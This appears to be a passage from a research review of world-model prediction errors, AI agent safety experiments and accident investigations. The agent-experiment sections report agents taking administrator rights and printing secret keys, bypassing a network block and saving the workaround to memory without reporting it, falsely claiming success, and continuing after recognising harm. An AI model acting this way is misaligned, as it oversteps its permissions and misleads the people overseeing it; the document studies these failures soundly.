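Some robot developers use world models that take an image of the scene and a list of movement commands, and generate a video of the expected result. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that compares these videos with recordings of the same commands being carried out in the real world.

The benchmark has 335 recordings of four tasks: picking fruit, hanging a towel, pouring water and pulling a drawer. Most show human hands or robots controlled by people, and 60 show a robot controlled by an AI system. The recordings with human operators last about two minutes each and contain several attempts, of which roughly 40% fail. Duan and colleagues included so many failures to check whether a model follows the commands it receives or shows success by default.

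Each model receives the first image and the full list of commands, but no later images. It gets a score from 0 to 100 for whether each attempt ends in the right physical state, whether the arm and objects follow their real paths, and whether they look right. Models that generate several camera views also get a score for the arm's position in all of them. Another AI model judges the physical outcomes. As a check, 119 people compared pairs of videos, and their preferences matched the scores in 88% to 93% of cases.

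Duan and colleagues tested seven models. IRASim, Ctrl-World, DreamDojo and GE-Sim 2.0 predicted only robots, JointControlVideo and OSCAR predicted only human hands, and Cosmos 3 Nano predicted both. The table covers one robot, the AgiBot G2, under human control. The overall score is the average of the three main scores.

| Model | Physical outcome, first 30 seconds | Physical outcome, full recording | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full recording |
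|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |

About 40% of the attempts failed, so as a rough comparison, a model that showed every attempt succeeding would be right about 60% of the time. Over the full recordings, only GE-Sim 2.0 reached that level.

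All the models were better at predicting the arm than the object it handled. In the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the path of the arm and 45.4 for the path of the object, and IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. This is probably because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the object's movement depends on details of contact. In one recording the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the model's video showed it holding the fruit. In another case the predicted arm stayed close to its real path, but the video showed a drawer still open after the real robot had closed it.

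A planner that relied on the fruit video would go on to move the fruit as if it had been grasped, when it was still on the table. The benchmark's scores do not show how common this error is, because the score for physical outcomes also counts the opposite error, in which the model shows a successful grasp as a miss.

The decline over the full recordings is an example of compounding error, but it probably overstates the problem for robots that plan again from a new image every few seconds. GE-Sim 2.0's rank may partly reflect its pretraining on data from an earlier AgiBot robot. Its lead over the next-best model fell from 19.9 points on the AgiBot G2 to 6.8 on YAM, a robot with a different build.

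### Checking predictions against results

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, studied whether comparing a robot's predictions with what happens as it works can distinguish successful runs from failures. In simulated environments, they tested Cosmos-Policy and LingBot-VA, two models that each choose a robot's actions and predict the resulting images. After each action, they measured how close the predicted image was to the actual one, using the model's internal representations of both.

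Runs with more accurate predictions were generally more likely to succeed. In a random pair of one successful and one failed run, the successful run had the better score about 77% of the time for Cosmos-Policy and 88% for LingBot-VA. However, these figures leave out the tasks on which failed runs had better scores on average.

Turning on a tap was one of the excluded tasks. Robots that failed at such tasks often stalled, so the scene hardly changed and the model easily predicted it accurately. Ruan and colleagues call this "background collapse". A monitor that checked only for prediction errors would have missed the failure.

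Ruan and colleagues also used consistency to choose between actions. The robot generated several candidate futures and chose the action whose predicted result agreed best with the others. The average success rate rose from 66.6% to 67.3% in one environment and from 90.2% to 93.0% in the other. These gains are small, and the method can fail when several predictions from one model share the same mistake.

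### Predicting the result of terminal commands

Text-based world models can make the same kind of optimistic error. In the GITHUB_WORKSPACE example from Imgrund and colleagues, the world model predicts a harmless clean-up because it assumes that this variable points to the project, as it does on the machines where such scripts usually run. The variable is actually unset, so when the agent runs the script, the script deletes the contents of /bin, a folder of essential system programs.

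Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a separate world model in this way. They tested two existing world models, the Chinese model Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model. They wrote descriptions of hard-to-predict scripts and had a language model turn them into 700 short scripts. For each script, the world models had to predict the exact text on the screen after 30 seconds and the exit code, a number that shows whether the script succeeded. The researchers then ran the scripts in an isolated environment to check the predictions. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted 91% of the exit codes and 48% of the screen texts correctly, while Code World Model predicted 77% and 23%.

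Imgrund and colleagues consider some causes of error fundamental because they would be hard for any simulator to overcome. One is the difficulty of predicting run time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish, so no world model can predict every run time correctly. In one test, a script calculated a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct output, 65,533, but the script had not finished after an hour. Both models underestimated the run time in 95% of cases. An agent that relied on such an estimate could tie up a machine with a calculation that was predicted to finish immediately.

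Non-deterministic programs, which can produce different results each time they run, cause a different difficulty. One script started three processes that each wrote a letter to the same place, in an order that depended on how the operating system scheduled them. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, but the real result was YXZ. Imgrund and colleagues suggest asking the world model for several predictions to reveal such uncertainty, although language models are poor at imitating true randomness.

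A world model may also lack information about the machine's configuration. Both models predicted that a command with a recently added option would work, but it failed because the test machine had an older version of the software. Both also predicted that a network connection called "eth0" was active on a machine that had no such connection. The unset variable is another example. Giving the model the software versions and live settings would prevent some of these errors, but it will always lack some details, and making a confident prediction without them is a fault in the model.

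Imgrund and colleagues also show that an attacker could exploit these weaknesses to get harmful commands past a check.

### High average accuracy and dangerous errors

Qwen-AgentWorld predicted exit codes with 91% accuracy, but a program that always predicted success would have scored 87% because most of the scripts succeeded. Qwen-AgentWorld's accuracy was much lower for the scripts that failed.

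| What happened | Number of scripts | Exit code correct, Qwen-AgentWorld | Exit code correct, Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished normally | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Ended with an error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

Thirteen scripts are too few for a precise error rate, but across both kinds of failure, Qwen-AgentWorld got the exit code wrong for about 47 of the 88 scripts that did not finish normally. A warning would be most useful when a script is going to fail in one of these ways.

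The choice of test cases has a large effect on such averages. Qwen-AgentWorld's developers built their own benchmark from 2,170 samples of AI agents working on established tasks (*Qwen-AgentWorld*, 2026). These samples are reasonable for measuring typical performance, but they may include few of the unusual situations that lead to accidents. Imgrund and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so their error rates would overstate how often the models fail in ordinary work. Neither test can measure how often dangerous errors occur in use, because that depends on how often an agent meets each kind of situation.

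Per-step accuracy can also make a long task look safer than it is. The random-wandering taxi network chose a legal turn about 99% of the time, but in tests by Beckmann and colleagues, 8.5% of its rides included at least one illegal turn.

These scores also don't reflect the amount of damage. A wrong prediction about which folder a command will delete may count as one error, the same as a wrong file name in a printed list. It may also not count at all, because a delete command normally prints nothing and reports success, whether it has removed build files or system programs. If the world model in the unset-variable example predicted an empty screen and a success exit code, its forecast would match the real result on both measures that Imgrund and colleagues used. To detect the error, a test would have to compare the files on the machine before and after the command.

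### From prediction to action

These experiments don't show what a complete system would do with a wrong prediction. An agent might look at the folder before deleting it, or act on other information that contradicts the prediction. It might also receive a correct warning and go ahead anyway. WorldOracle replays fixed commands, and Imgrund and colleagues scored the predictions without letting an agent act on them. A choice fault cannot occur in either test, because the model being tested doesn't decide what to do.

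*Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) tested whether video models' predictions could guide a robot's actions. A separate model worked out which robot movements would produce the events in a generated video, and those movements were then tried in the real world. For most video models, almost none of the attempts succeeded. The best model succeeded 40.74% of the time. The separate model may have caused some of the failures, but a realistic video was clearly not enough to guide a robot.

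Tests of this kind are rare. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), a survey of 160 benchmarks, found only four that carry predictions through to executed actions, and concluded that existing evidence cannot establish whether world models make robots better. *GigaWorld-1* describes a study that paired each of more than 324,000 simulated robot runs with a real one, and notes that researchers still poorly understand what makes a world model reliable for evaluating a robot's control system. For text-based agents, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) compares an agent's success rates in simulated and real environments. Even if the two rates were close, the agent could be failing on different tasks in each environment.

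Reka's *WorldModelGym* evaluates a world model by what happens in the real environment when an agent acts on the model's predictions. Errors that never affect a decision therefore do not lower the score. A single error that leads to a destructive action can outweigh many accurate predictions, but only if the test includes a situation where that error matters.

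## Experiments on how AI agents act when their environment misleads them

A wrong prediction causes harm only when a system acts on it. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 gave complete AI agents ordinary tasks in environments where a file was missing, a request was ambiguous or a stored record was out of date. Most involved no attacker and no false statement by the operator, unlike replications of the Claude incidents, in which the operator did make false statements. Some agents acted on a false belief, while others had the right information and continued anyway.

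### Broken links and missing files

In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple requests, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and made each request run into one common error. They define an "accidental meltdown" as unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows such an error without any malicious input.

The experiments tested eight models: six from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, plus Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.20. Each model worked through a harness, software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. The four harnesses were OpenAI's Codex, Magentic-One, HAL Generalist Agent and Claw Code. A smaller trial of 80 runs used Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

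The researchers examined records of GPT-5 at work and listed 13 types of unsafe behaviour. These include searching unrelated files, contacting strangers, getting around a website's limits, taking administrator rights, switching off security checks on web connections and making false claims to the user. A language model then labelled every run and rated the severity of each behaviour as low, medium or high. Human experts checked 260 behaviours and agreed with 96.5% of the labels and 89.2% of the severity ratings.

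At least one behaviour of medium or high severity occurred in 1,297 of 2,000 runs, or about 65%. The rate depended strongly on the error. The table leaves out the Claude Code trial.

| Error | Runs | Runs with medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A website refuses access because of too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| A file requires administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| A local file is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
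| The system denies permission to read a file | 180 | 80.0% |
| A web address leads to a "not found" error | 840 | 69.5% |
| A web page loads without the requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
| A script needs software that is not installed | 180 | 10.6% |

Jha and colleagues also ran the same tasks without the errors. In 406 successful runs, they found one unsafe behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. This is good evidence that the errors triggered the unsafe behaviour.

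However, the 65% includes actions that an agent planned but never tried and actions that failed, so it is not a rate of completed harm. The agents' emails went through a tool that only simulated sending. Some of the behaviours are also debatable, such as a broad search for a missing web page, which can count as medium severity even if everything the agent finds is public.

### The figure of 164 out of 208

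Jha and colleagues looked for 13 types of meltdown behaviour in each of 16 pairings of a model with a harness, which makes 208 combinations. They also report that in 164 of these, the pairing showed the behaviour at medium or high severity at least once.

A behaviour that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared in every run, so the figure shows how widespread the behaviours are, not how likely an agent is to misbehave. Pairings with more runs also had more chances to show each behaviour. The four that used GPT-5 had 228 runs with errors each, compared with 84 for each of the others. Including the Claude Code trial changes the count to 173 out of 221.

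### False beliefs and knowing workarounds

Most of the error messages were accurate. When a computer denied access to a file, the agent correctly learned that it had no access, so its next action was mainly a matter of choice. In one run, a user asked an agent based on GPT-5.4 for a value stored in a protected file. After the agent was denied access, it searched the machine and found it could use administrator rights. It then printed all the machine's settings, which contained the requested value and the researchers' secret key for OpenAI's services.

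The agent might have believed it had the authority to use those rights, since the user had asked for the value and the machine required no password. The instructions did not settle whether this was true. But that belief would not justify printing every other secret as well, so printing them was a choice fault.

In another run, the model was clearly at fault. An agent based on GPT-5 could not find a data file, so it requested a stored copy from Google and received a search page instead. Although the opening text identified it as a web page, the agent treated the page's code as the missing data, calculated statistics from it and presented them as findings.

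The harness also affected what agents told users. In the "not found" test, GPT-5 made false or unsupported claims 80 times in 120 runs with Codex, but only once or twice in 120 runs with each of the other harnesses. Across all models, the agents' final reports omitted about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours, and 41% of those the agents had successfully carried out.

Five of the 13 behaviours became more common as OpenAI's models became more capable, though evidence for this trend in other models is limited. Setting GPT-5 to reason for longer did not reduce the overall rate. This suggests that ignorance is not the main cause, since we might otherwise expect more capable models to do better. In the trial with Opus 4.8, 53 of 80 runs included a medium- or high-severity behaviour, although that agent concealed or misreported less than most.

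In one of those runs, the agent noticed that the network blocked a website, stopped, and saved a note about the block. A setting that makes Claude Code persist until it reaches its goal then prompted it to continue. The agent bypassed the block and added working instructions for doing so to its permanent memory, so the workaround could outlast the task. Its final report mentioned the bypass but not the memory change.

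### Blind goal-directedness

Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, Nvidia and the University of California, Riverside, studied agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. *Just Do It!?* defines "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue a user's goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe, reliable or suitable in context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks of three types, all run in virtual machines.

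In 30 tasks, a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context. For example, a user asks the agent to share an agenda with colleagues, but the document also contains private notes. Another 30 tasks are ambiguous. In one, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often guess from the names and run the one that deletes everything. The last 30 tasks are contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

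A language model judged whether each agent intended an undesirable action and whether it carried the action out. The judge agreed with human reviewers in 94% of sampled cases, but it was sometimes too strict on impossible tasks, where it flagged agents that started work and then stopped when they noticed the problem.

On average, the nine models intended an undesirable action in 80.8% of tasks and completed it in 41.3%. The researchers then instructed the models to consider safety and context and to pause and reflect before each step. The table gives the results for six of the models.

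| Model | Intended, normal prompt | Intended, reflective prompt | Completed, normal prompt | Completed, reflective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 21.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 45.6% | 35.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 44.4% | 54.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.5% | 61.1% | 45.5% | 29.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 82.1% | 57.7% | 50.7% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.8% | 77.7% | 17.7% | 12.1% |
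| Average of all nine | 80.8% | 61.4% | 41.3% | 27.3% |

Llama's low completion rate reflects a lack of skill, since it intended undesirable actions as often as the larger models. The large improvement in Claude Opus 4 suggests that it could often notice the problem but did not look for it without a reminder.

Shayegani and colleagues also examined whether the agents recognised the harm. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini showed blind goal-directedness in a combined 213 tasks. In 186 of these (87%), the agent did not recognise the harm or contradiction. In the other 27, it recognised the harm or contradiction but continued anyway.

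The 27 cases are choice faults. In one example, o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure and recommended safer ones, but then set the insecure ones. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a user wanted to reserve 20,000 GB on a 54 GB disk, but tried to do it anyway because the user had asked.

The 186 cases are more mixed. An agent that has an agenda open but overlooks the private notes in it commits a model fault, because it had the information. An agent that runs one of two scripts without reading either has no evidence about which is the right one. It could have read both, so guessing is a choice fault, even though the agent never recognised the danger.

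### Later desktop agents

Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested two later models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus, on 300 new desktop tasks with harmless instructions. Just over half contain phishing sites, pop-ups and other hazards planted in the environment. In the remaining 141, the harm comes from the agent's own actions, such as sending an outsider a document that contains passwords.

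On this second group, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 62.4% of tasks and Claude 4.5 Opus in 40.4%. The open-source agents averaged above 90%. These results are not directly comparable with those from BLIND-ACT because the tasks differ. A task counted as harmful if the agent caused harm in any of three attempts, so the rate for a single attempt could be as low as a third of these figures.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average rate of harm rose from 62.4% to 92.2% when GPT-5 divided up the tasks and passed it the parts. Ding and colleagues found that the model could not work out the user's original intention from the separate parts. An agent that receives only part of a task may have nothing in its inputs to show where a step is leading, so the way the system shares information may be partly responsible for the harm.

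### Outdated memory

Memory lets an agent skip work it has already done, but what it has stored may no longer be true. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, give the example of an agent that repays a friend for dinner. It looks up the friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and saves the result. The number later passes to someone else. The next time, the agent relies on the saved result and pays a stranger.

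Ren and Zhang built a benchmark of 787 tasks in simulated applications, with six rounds per task. In one version they changed the underlying database after the third round without telling the agent, and in another they left it alone. On the 700 tasks in their main comparison, the success rate of an agent with ordinary memory fell from 83% to 18% after the change, but barely fell when the database stayed the same. The agent with memory also took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, a rate of 16.8%, while an agent without memory did so once (0.1%).

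The stored notes were accurate when the agent made them, so these are upstream faults caused by stale state. Paying the saved account was also reasonable given what the agent believed, unless we expect a new check before every payment. Some benchmarks do expect fresh checks. *LPS-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which a tool's readings lag behind recent changes, and an agent fails if it relies on an old check for a later high-impact action. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) scores whether an agent gathers evidence about the right item, in its current state, before taking a consequential step. The change can also happen within a single task. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), a file changes right after the agent reads it.

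In other cases the agent has enough information to notice the change. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had six models complete a task with a calendar, a task list or a mail service, and then a second task of the same kind. For some agents, the service changed silently between the two tasks. For instance, the calendar's "attendees" field was renamed "guests". If an agent used the old name, the calendar accepted the request but ignored the field, and stored an event with no participants.

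| Documentation | Success without earlier experience | Success with current experience | Success with outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains what the values mean | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Gives only the permitted range of values | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The 49% comes from tests in which the agent received an up-to-date description of the tool along with the request. The description listed "guests", but about half of the agents still failed. These failures are model faults, because the agents already had accurate and sufficient information.

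In the tests with incomplete documentation, by contrast, a priority of 1 might change from the highest to the lowest without any description of the new meaning. The agent was then relying on outdated experience that it could not have corrected in advance, but it could still have checked the result afterwards by reading the stored entry.

At most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before making a change, whether or not their experience was still valid. Announcing that the service had been updated made little difference.

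*ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counts how often agents try commands that stopped working after a rule change. Claude Sonnet 5 did this 2.33 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. When the benchmark combined this change with its other difficulties, Claude Sonnet 5's figure rose to 5.32. Giving agents a memory reduced these attempts for some models but increased them for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Errors that agents notice but still repeat

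An agent may notice that information is wrong and still act on it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios in which facts about a user's life have changed, found that models can recognise a memory as outdated without applying the new information. They were especially likely to err when the user's question assumed the old fact was still true.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports a similar gap with corrupted tool results. Some agents questioned a result and even stated the correct value in their reasoning, then gave the user the wrong one without a warning, so a false belief alone doesn't explain these answers. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), agents that received persistently misleading tool results did worse than agents that received no results at all.

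### False reports of success

Agents can also misinform users about what they have done. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, when the documentation was complete, agents with outdated experience reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. The service had correctly replied that it accepted the request, but the agents took this to mean that it had stored what they asked for.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed false reports in a less controlled setting. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. Two of the agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used Kimi K2.5. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task although the state of the system showed that it had not. Some agents claimed to have deleted confidential information that was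 still accessible.

In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a password secret and later to delete the email about the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After the researcher pressed it and twice approved a drastic alternative, the agent reset its local email program but announced that it had reset the account. It lost access to its mail and had not properly verified that the secret was gone.

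If the agent took the reset to be the same as deleting the message, it made a model fault about the effect of its action. Either way, disabling its owner's email set-up at another person's request was a choice fault. The agent's messages do not show what it took to be true, and Shapira and colleagues use words such as "believed" only as shorthand for behaviour.

A simpler failure occurred when a user told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent answered the same messages repeatedly because it had no rule for when to stop. The researchers asked it to devise a way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail.

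Many of the participants were trying to break the agents, and the study was not designed to estimate how often such failures happen.

### Contrived tasks and everyday rates

Critics can object that these experiments, especially BLIND-ACT, exaggerate the danger because researchers designed the tasks to cause trouble. Shayegani and colleagues tested candidate tasks for BLIND-ACT on several agents and removed those that did not reliably produce blind goal-directedness, so the 80.8% figure cannot be used as an estimate for everyday work.

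All the runs took place in virtual machines, but some accounts have presented the results as actual harm. Danelski (2026), in the UC Riverside article *Blind Ambition*, wrote that the agents "caused damage 41% of the time". *AI Agents Cause Digital Harm Through Blind Goal Pursuit*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, classes the study as an incident in which harm occurred.

Experiments with a matched comparison best answer the objection. Missing files and broken links are routine, and the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* almost never behaved unsafely on the same tasks when these faults were absent. Ren and Zhang's agents with ordinary memory failed far more often after the database changed than when it stayed the same. Silent errors also occur in real systems. Xu and colleagues cite a test of five interfaces in commercial use, four of which ignored an unknown field without reporting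 an error. The matched comparisons establish that ordinary faults can cause unsafe actions, but not how often agents encounter such faults.

Jha and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they tested only a few kinds of error. That description is reasonable for the variety of unsafe behaviour but not for its frequency, since every run in their main test contained an error and no user was available to answer questions. If one everyday task in 50 ran into a similar error and the 65% rate still applied, the agent would plan, attempt or complete an unsafe action in about 1.3% of tasks. Agents have also destroyed real data, including a company's database in a case Danelski mentions, but calculating a rate from such cases would require knowing how many similar tasks ended without harm.

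## Accident investigations of aircraft, spacecraft and industrial machines

Accident investigators work backwards from the harm. In aviation and spaceflight, they often have second-by-second records of each sensor's readings and the machine's actions, so they can sometimes establish a system's picture of the world when it acted. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) also gives them an accident model, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process (STAMP), which treats safety as a problem of control.

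### STAMP and process models

In STAMP, a controller is anything that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it, such as a thermostat, a pilot, a flight computer or the head of an oil company. Each controller relies on a process model, which covers the current state of the process, the relationships that should hold between its variables, and the ways its state can change. A simple thermostat's model needs little more than the current and target temperatures, while air traffic control needs a very large model. The controller uses its model to choose commands and updates the model with feedback.

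If the process model does not match the real process, the controller can issue a dangerous command even though no component has failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on applying these ideas, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. The very sensitive sensors on its legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but the software's requirements did not include it. The software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

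According to Leveson, a process model may be wrong from the beginning, or it may become wrong because feedback is false, missing or late, or because the controller updates it incorrectly. False feedback is an upstream fault, while an incorrect update from good feedback is a model fault. A model that was wrong from the beginning also counts as a model fault if the machine had adequate readings, even though an engineer made the original mistake.

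Leveson's claim that every controller needs a model resembles the conclusion of the good regulator theorem, which critics think goes further than the theorem's proof supports. Her claim is weaker, because in STAMP even a couple of stored numbers count as a model. This makes it easier to defend but less informative.

### How STPA traces an unsafe command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Engineers can use it before they build anything. They list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control loops, and ask when each command would be dangerous. A controller can fail to give a necessary command, give one that is unsafe in the circumstances, give it at the wrong time, or continue it too long or stop it too soon.

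The description of an unsafe command has to state the true condition of the process, as in "The brake unit applies the brakes during a normal take-off." Leveson and Thomas reject a version in which the unit brakes because it wrongly believes that the aircraft is landing, since this confuses the event with one of its possible causes. Engineers consider beliefs in the next step, when they work backwards from the command.

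One of the handbook's examples is an automatic brake unit that does not brake after landing. The unit might do this if its process model still had the aircraft in flight, which could happen if no touchdown signal arrived. The engineers then ask why the signal might not arrive:

- The wheels may slide on a film of water and turn too slowly.
- A filter may delay the wheel-speed reading.
- In a crosswind, the sensors may give conflicting indications of whether the aircraft is on the ground.
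- A sensor or switch may have failed.

Only the last of these is a component failure. The command could also be missing because of a different false belief, that the aircraft has already stopped. The wheel-speed signal can briefly fall to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so a correct reading can lead to this false belief. Each of these causes needs a different fix.

### Lufthansa 2904

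On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320, Lufthansa flight 2904, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft could brake with spoilers (wing panels that reduce lift), thrust reversers (which redirect the engines' thrust forwards) and ordinary wheel brakes. Thrust reversers are dangerous in the air, so the software kept them locked until sensor readings indicated a landing. The table gives the conditions and timings from the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994).

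| System | Condition | Time after the first wheels touched |
|---|---|---|
| Spoilers | Both main landing-gear struts compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kg, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides | Fully deployed after 11 seconds |
| Thrust reversers | Both struts compressed | Started to move after 12 seconds, full power after 14 |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed above a threshold | Started to work after about 13 seconds |

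The report gives inconsistent thresholds for the wheel brakes, 72 knots in some places and 80% of a computed reference speed in another. The pilots' manual had similar problems. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin rewrote the manual's description of the braking systems in a formal notation, which helped identify ambiguities and gaps.

Other crews had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots added 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed. They also had a strong tailwind. The pilot tilted the aircraft to the right to counter the crosswind, and the right wheels touched first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. At that speed the wings still carried too much of the weight for the left strut to compress. It compressed nine seconds later, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway. The crew could not override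 the lock on the spoilers and reversers. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots (about 130 km/h).

The pilots and the software made opposite mistakes. The bounce of the right wheels gave the crew the false impression that both sides were down, so they tried to brake when they could still have taken off again. The software still treated the aircraft as airborne when it was already rolling along the runway. Its inputs correctly showed that the left strut had not compressed. The mistake was in the rule that engineers had written for recognising a landing, which makes it a model fault. They had good reason to make the rule strict, since a looser one would have made it easier for the reversers to open in flight.

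The software's contribution is less clear than short accounts of the accident suggest. Leveson and Thomas describe only the locked reversers. The Warsaw commission named the crew's decisions as the cause, and the aircraft's design and poor information in the manual as further influences. The tailwind was well above the permitted 10 knots, and the cockpit displays showed it. But the aircraft covered 755 metres in the nine seconds before the left strut compressed, and the commission estimated it needed about 310 metres more runway to stop. Earlier braking might therefore have been just enough to stop it on the runway.

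A similar accident happened in Moscow in 2012, according to Leveson and Thomas. A Tupolev touched down softly in a crosswind, the weight switches did not activate, and the reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and raised engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers shut, the added power pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

### Schiaparelli

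Schiaparelli was a test lander that the European Space Agency (ESA) sent to Mars in 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the findings of the inquiry board, which Tolker-Nielsen chaired as ESA's inspector general.

The software tracked the lander's orientation by adding up readings from a sensor that measured rotation. When the parachute opened, the lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second, faster than the sensor could measure. The sensor set a flag to show that it had reached its limit. While the flag was set, the software calculated the orientation as if the lander were turning steadily in one direction at the maximum rate, but the lander was swinging back and forth. This produced an error of about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

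The engineers had expected the flag to stay up for 15 milliseconds. It stayed up for about a second, according to an ESA statement quoted in *European Mars Lander Crash Caused by 1-Second Glitch*. If the error grew in proportion to time, it would have been only about 2.5 degrees after 15 milliseconds. The inquiry board concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

The wrong orientation did no damage until the software combined it with a correct measurement. A radar measured the distance to the ground along the lander's axis, and the software converted this to a height:

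height = measured distance × cos(angle from the vertical)

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a measured distance of 3.7 km becomes a height of about −3.6 km, which is below the surface of Mars.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | The parachute is released, and the rotation sensor soon reaches its limit |
| 14:46:19 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | After more than five seconds of failed consistency checks, the software uses the radar data anyway |
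| 14:46:49 | The lander drops its parachute and rear shell |
| 14:46:51 | The thrusters start |
| 14:46:54 | The thrusters stop, at a height of about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres per second |

The thrusters stopped because the software was designed to switch them off once the lander's energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a limit. The estimated height was a large negative number, so the calculated energy was immediately below that limit.

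All three kinds of fault contributed. The flag that stayed up too long was an upstream fault. Treating the sensor's limit as a steady rotation was a model fault, since the flag showed that the reading was unreliable. The closest thing to a choice fault came at 14:46:46. The software had detected that its information was inconsistent, and within three seconds it irreversibly dropped the parachute. The AI agents that questioned a tool's result and then used it anyway made a similar error, but Schiaparelli's engineers had made the choice in advance. They reasoned that the lander could not land without its radar, so the software should use the radar regardless of the check results. They had also expected any conflict to come from the radar, and gave the software no way to test its own estimate of the lander's orientation.

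The estimate that the lander was pointing at the sky was impossible, because in that position it would not have received radar echoes from the ground. Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple checks, such as that height cannot be negative and cannot drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. The board thought the lander might have landed safely even after the first error, using the instruments it had.

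The investigators found no broken component. The rotation sensor worked as designed, and the software met its specification. They did find a sign error in how the software handled the sensor's limit, but tests showed that it had not affected the outcome, because a large error in either direction would have had the same result.

### Boeing 737 MAX

The angle of attack is the angle between an aircraft's wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down at high angles of attack. MCAS operates when a pilot is flying manually with the flaps up.

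On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the sea soon after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the false angle-of-attack readings to a sensor that mechanics had fitted the day before. The sensor had an error of 21 degrees, which the installation test missed. At one point in the flight, the left sensor read 18 degrees and the right one −3. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported that investigators found MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, depended too heavily on a single sensor.

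According to the flight recorder, the automatic system, MCAS, pushed the nose down for about ten seconds when the flaps first reached the fully retracted position. The crew extended the flaps, then retracted them again. From 23:25:27 UTC, MCAS activated 11 times in just over two and a half minutes, for two to seven seconds each time. The pilots countered every activation by trimming the nose up, but this did not change the false angle reading MCAS was acting on, and a few seconds later it activated again.

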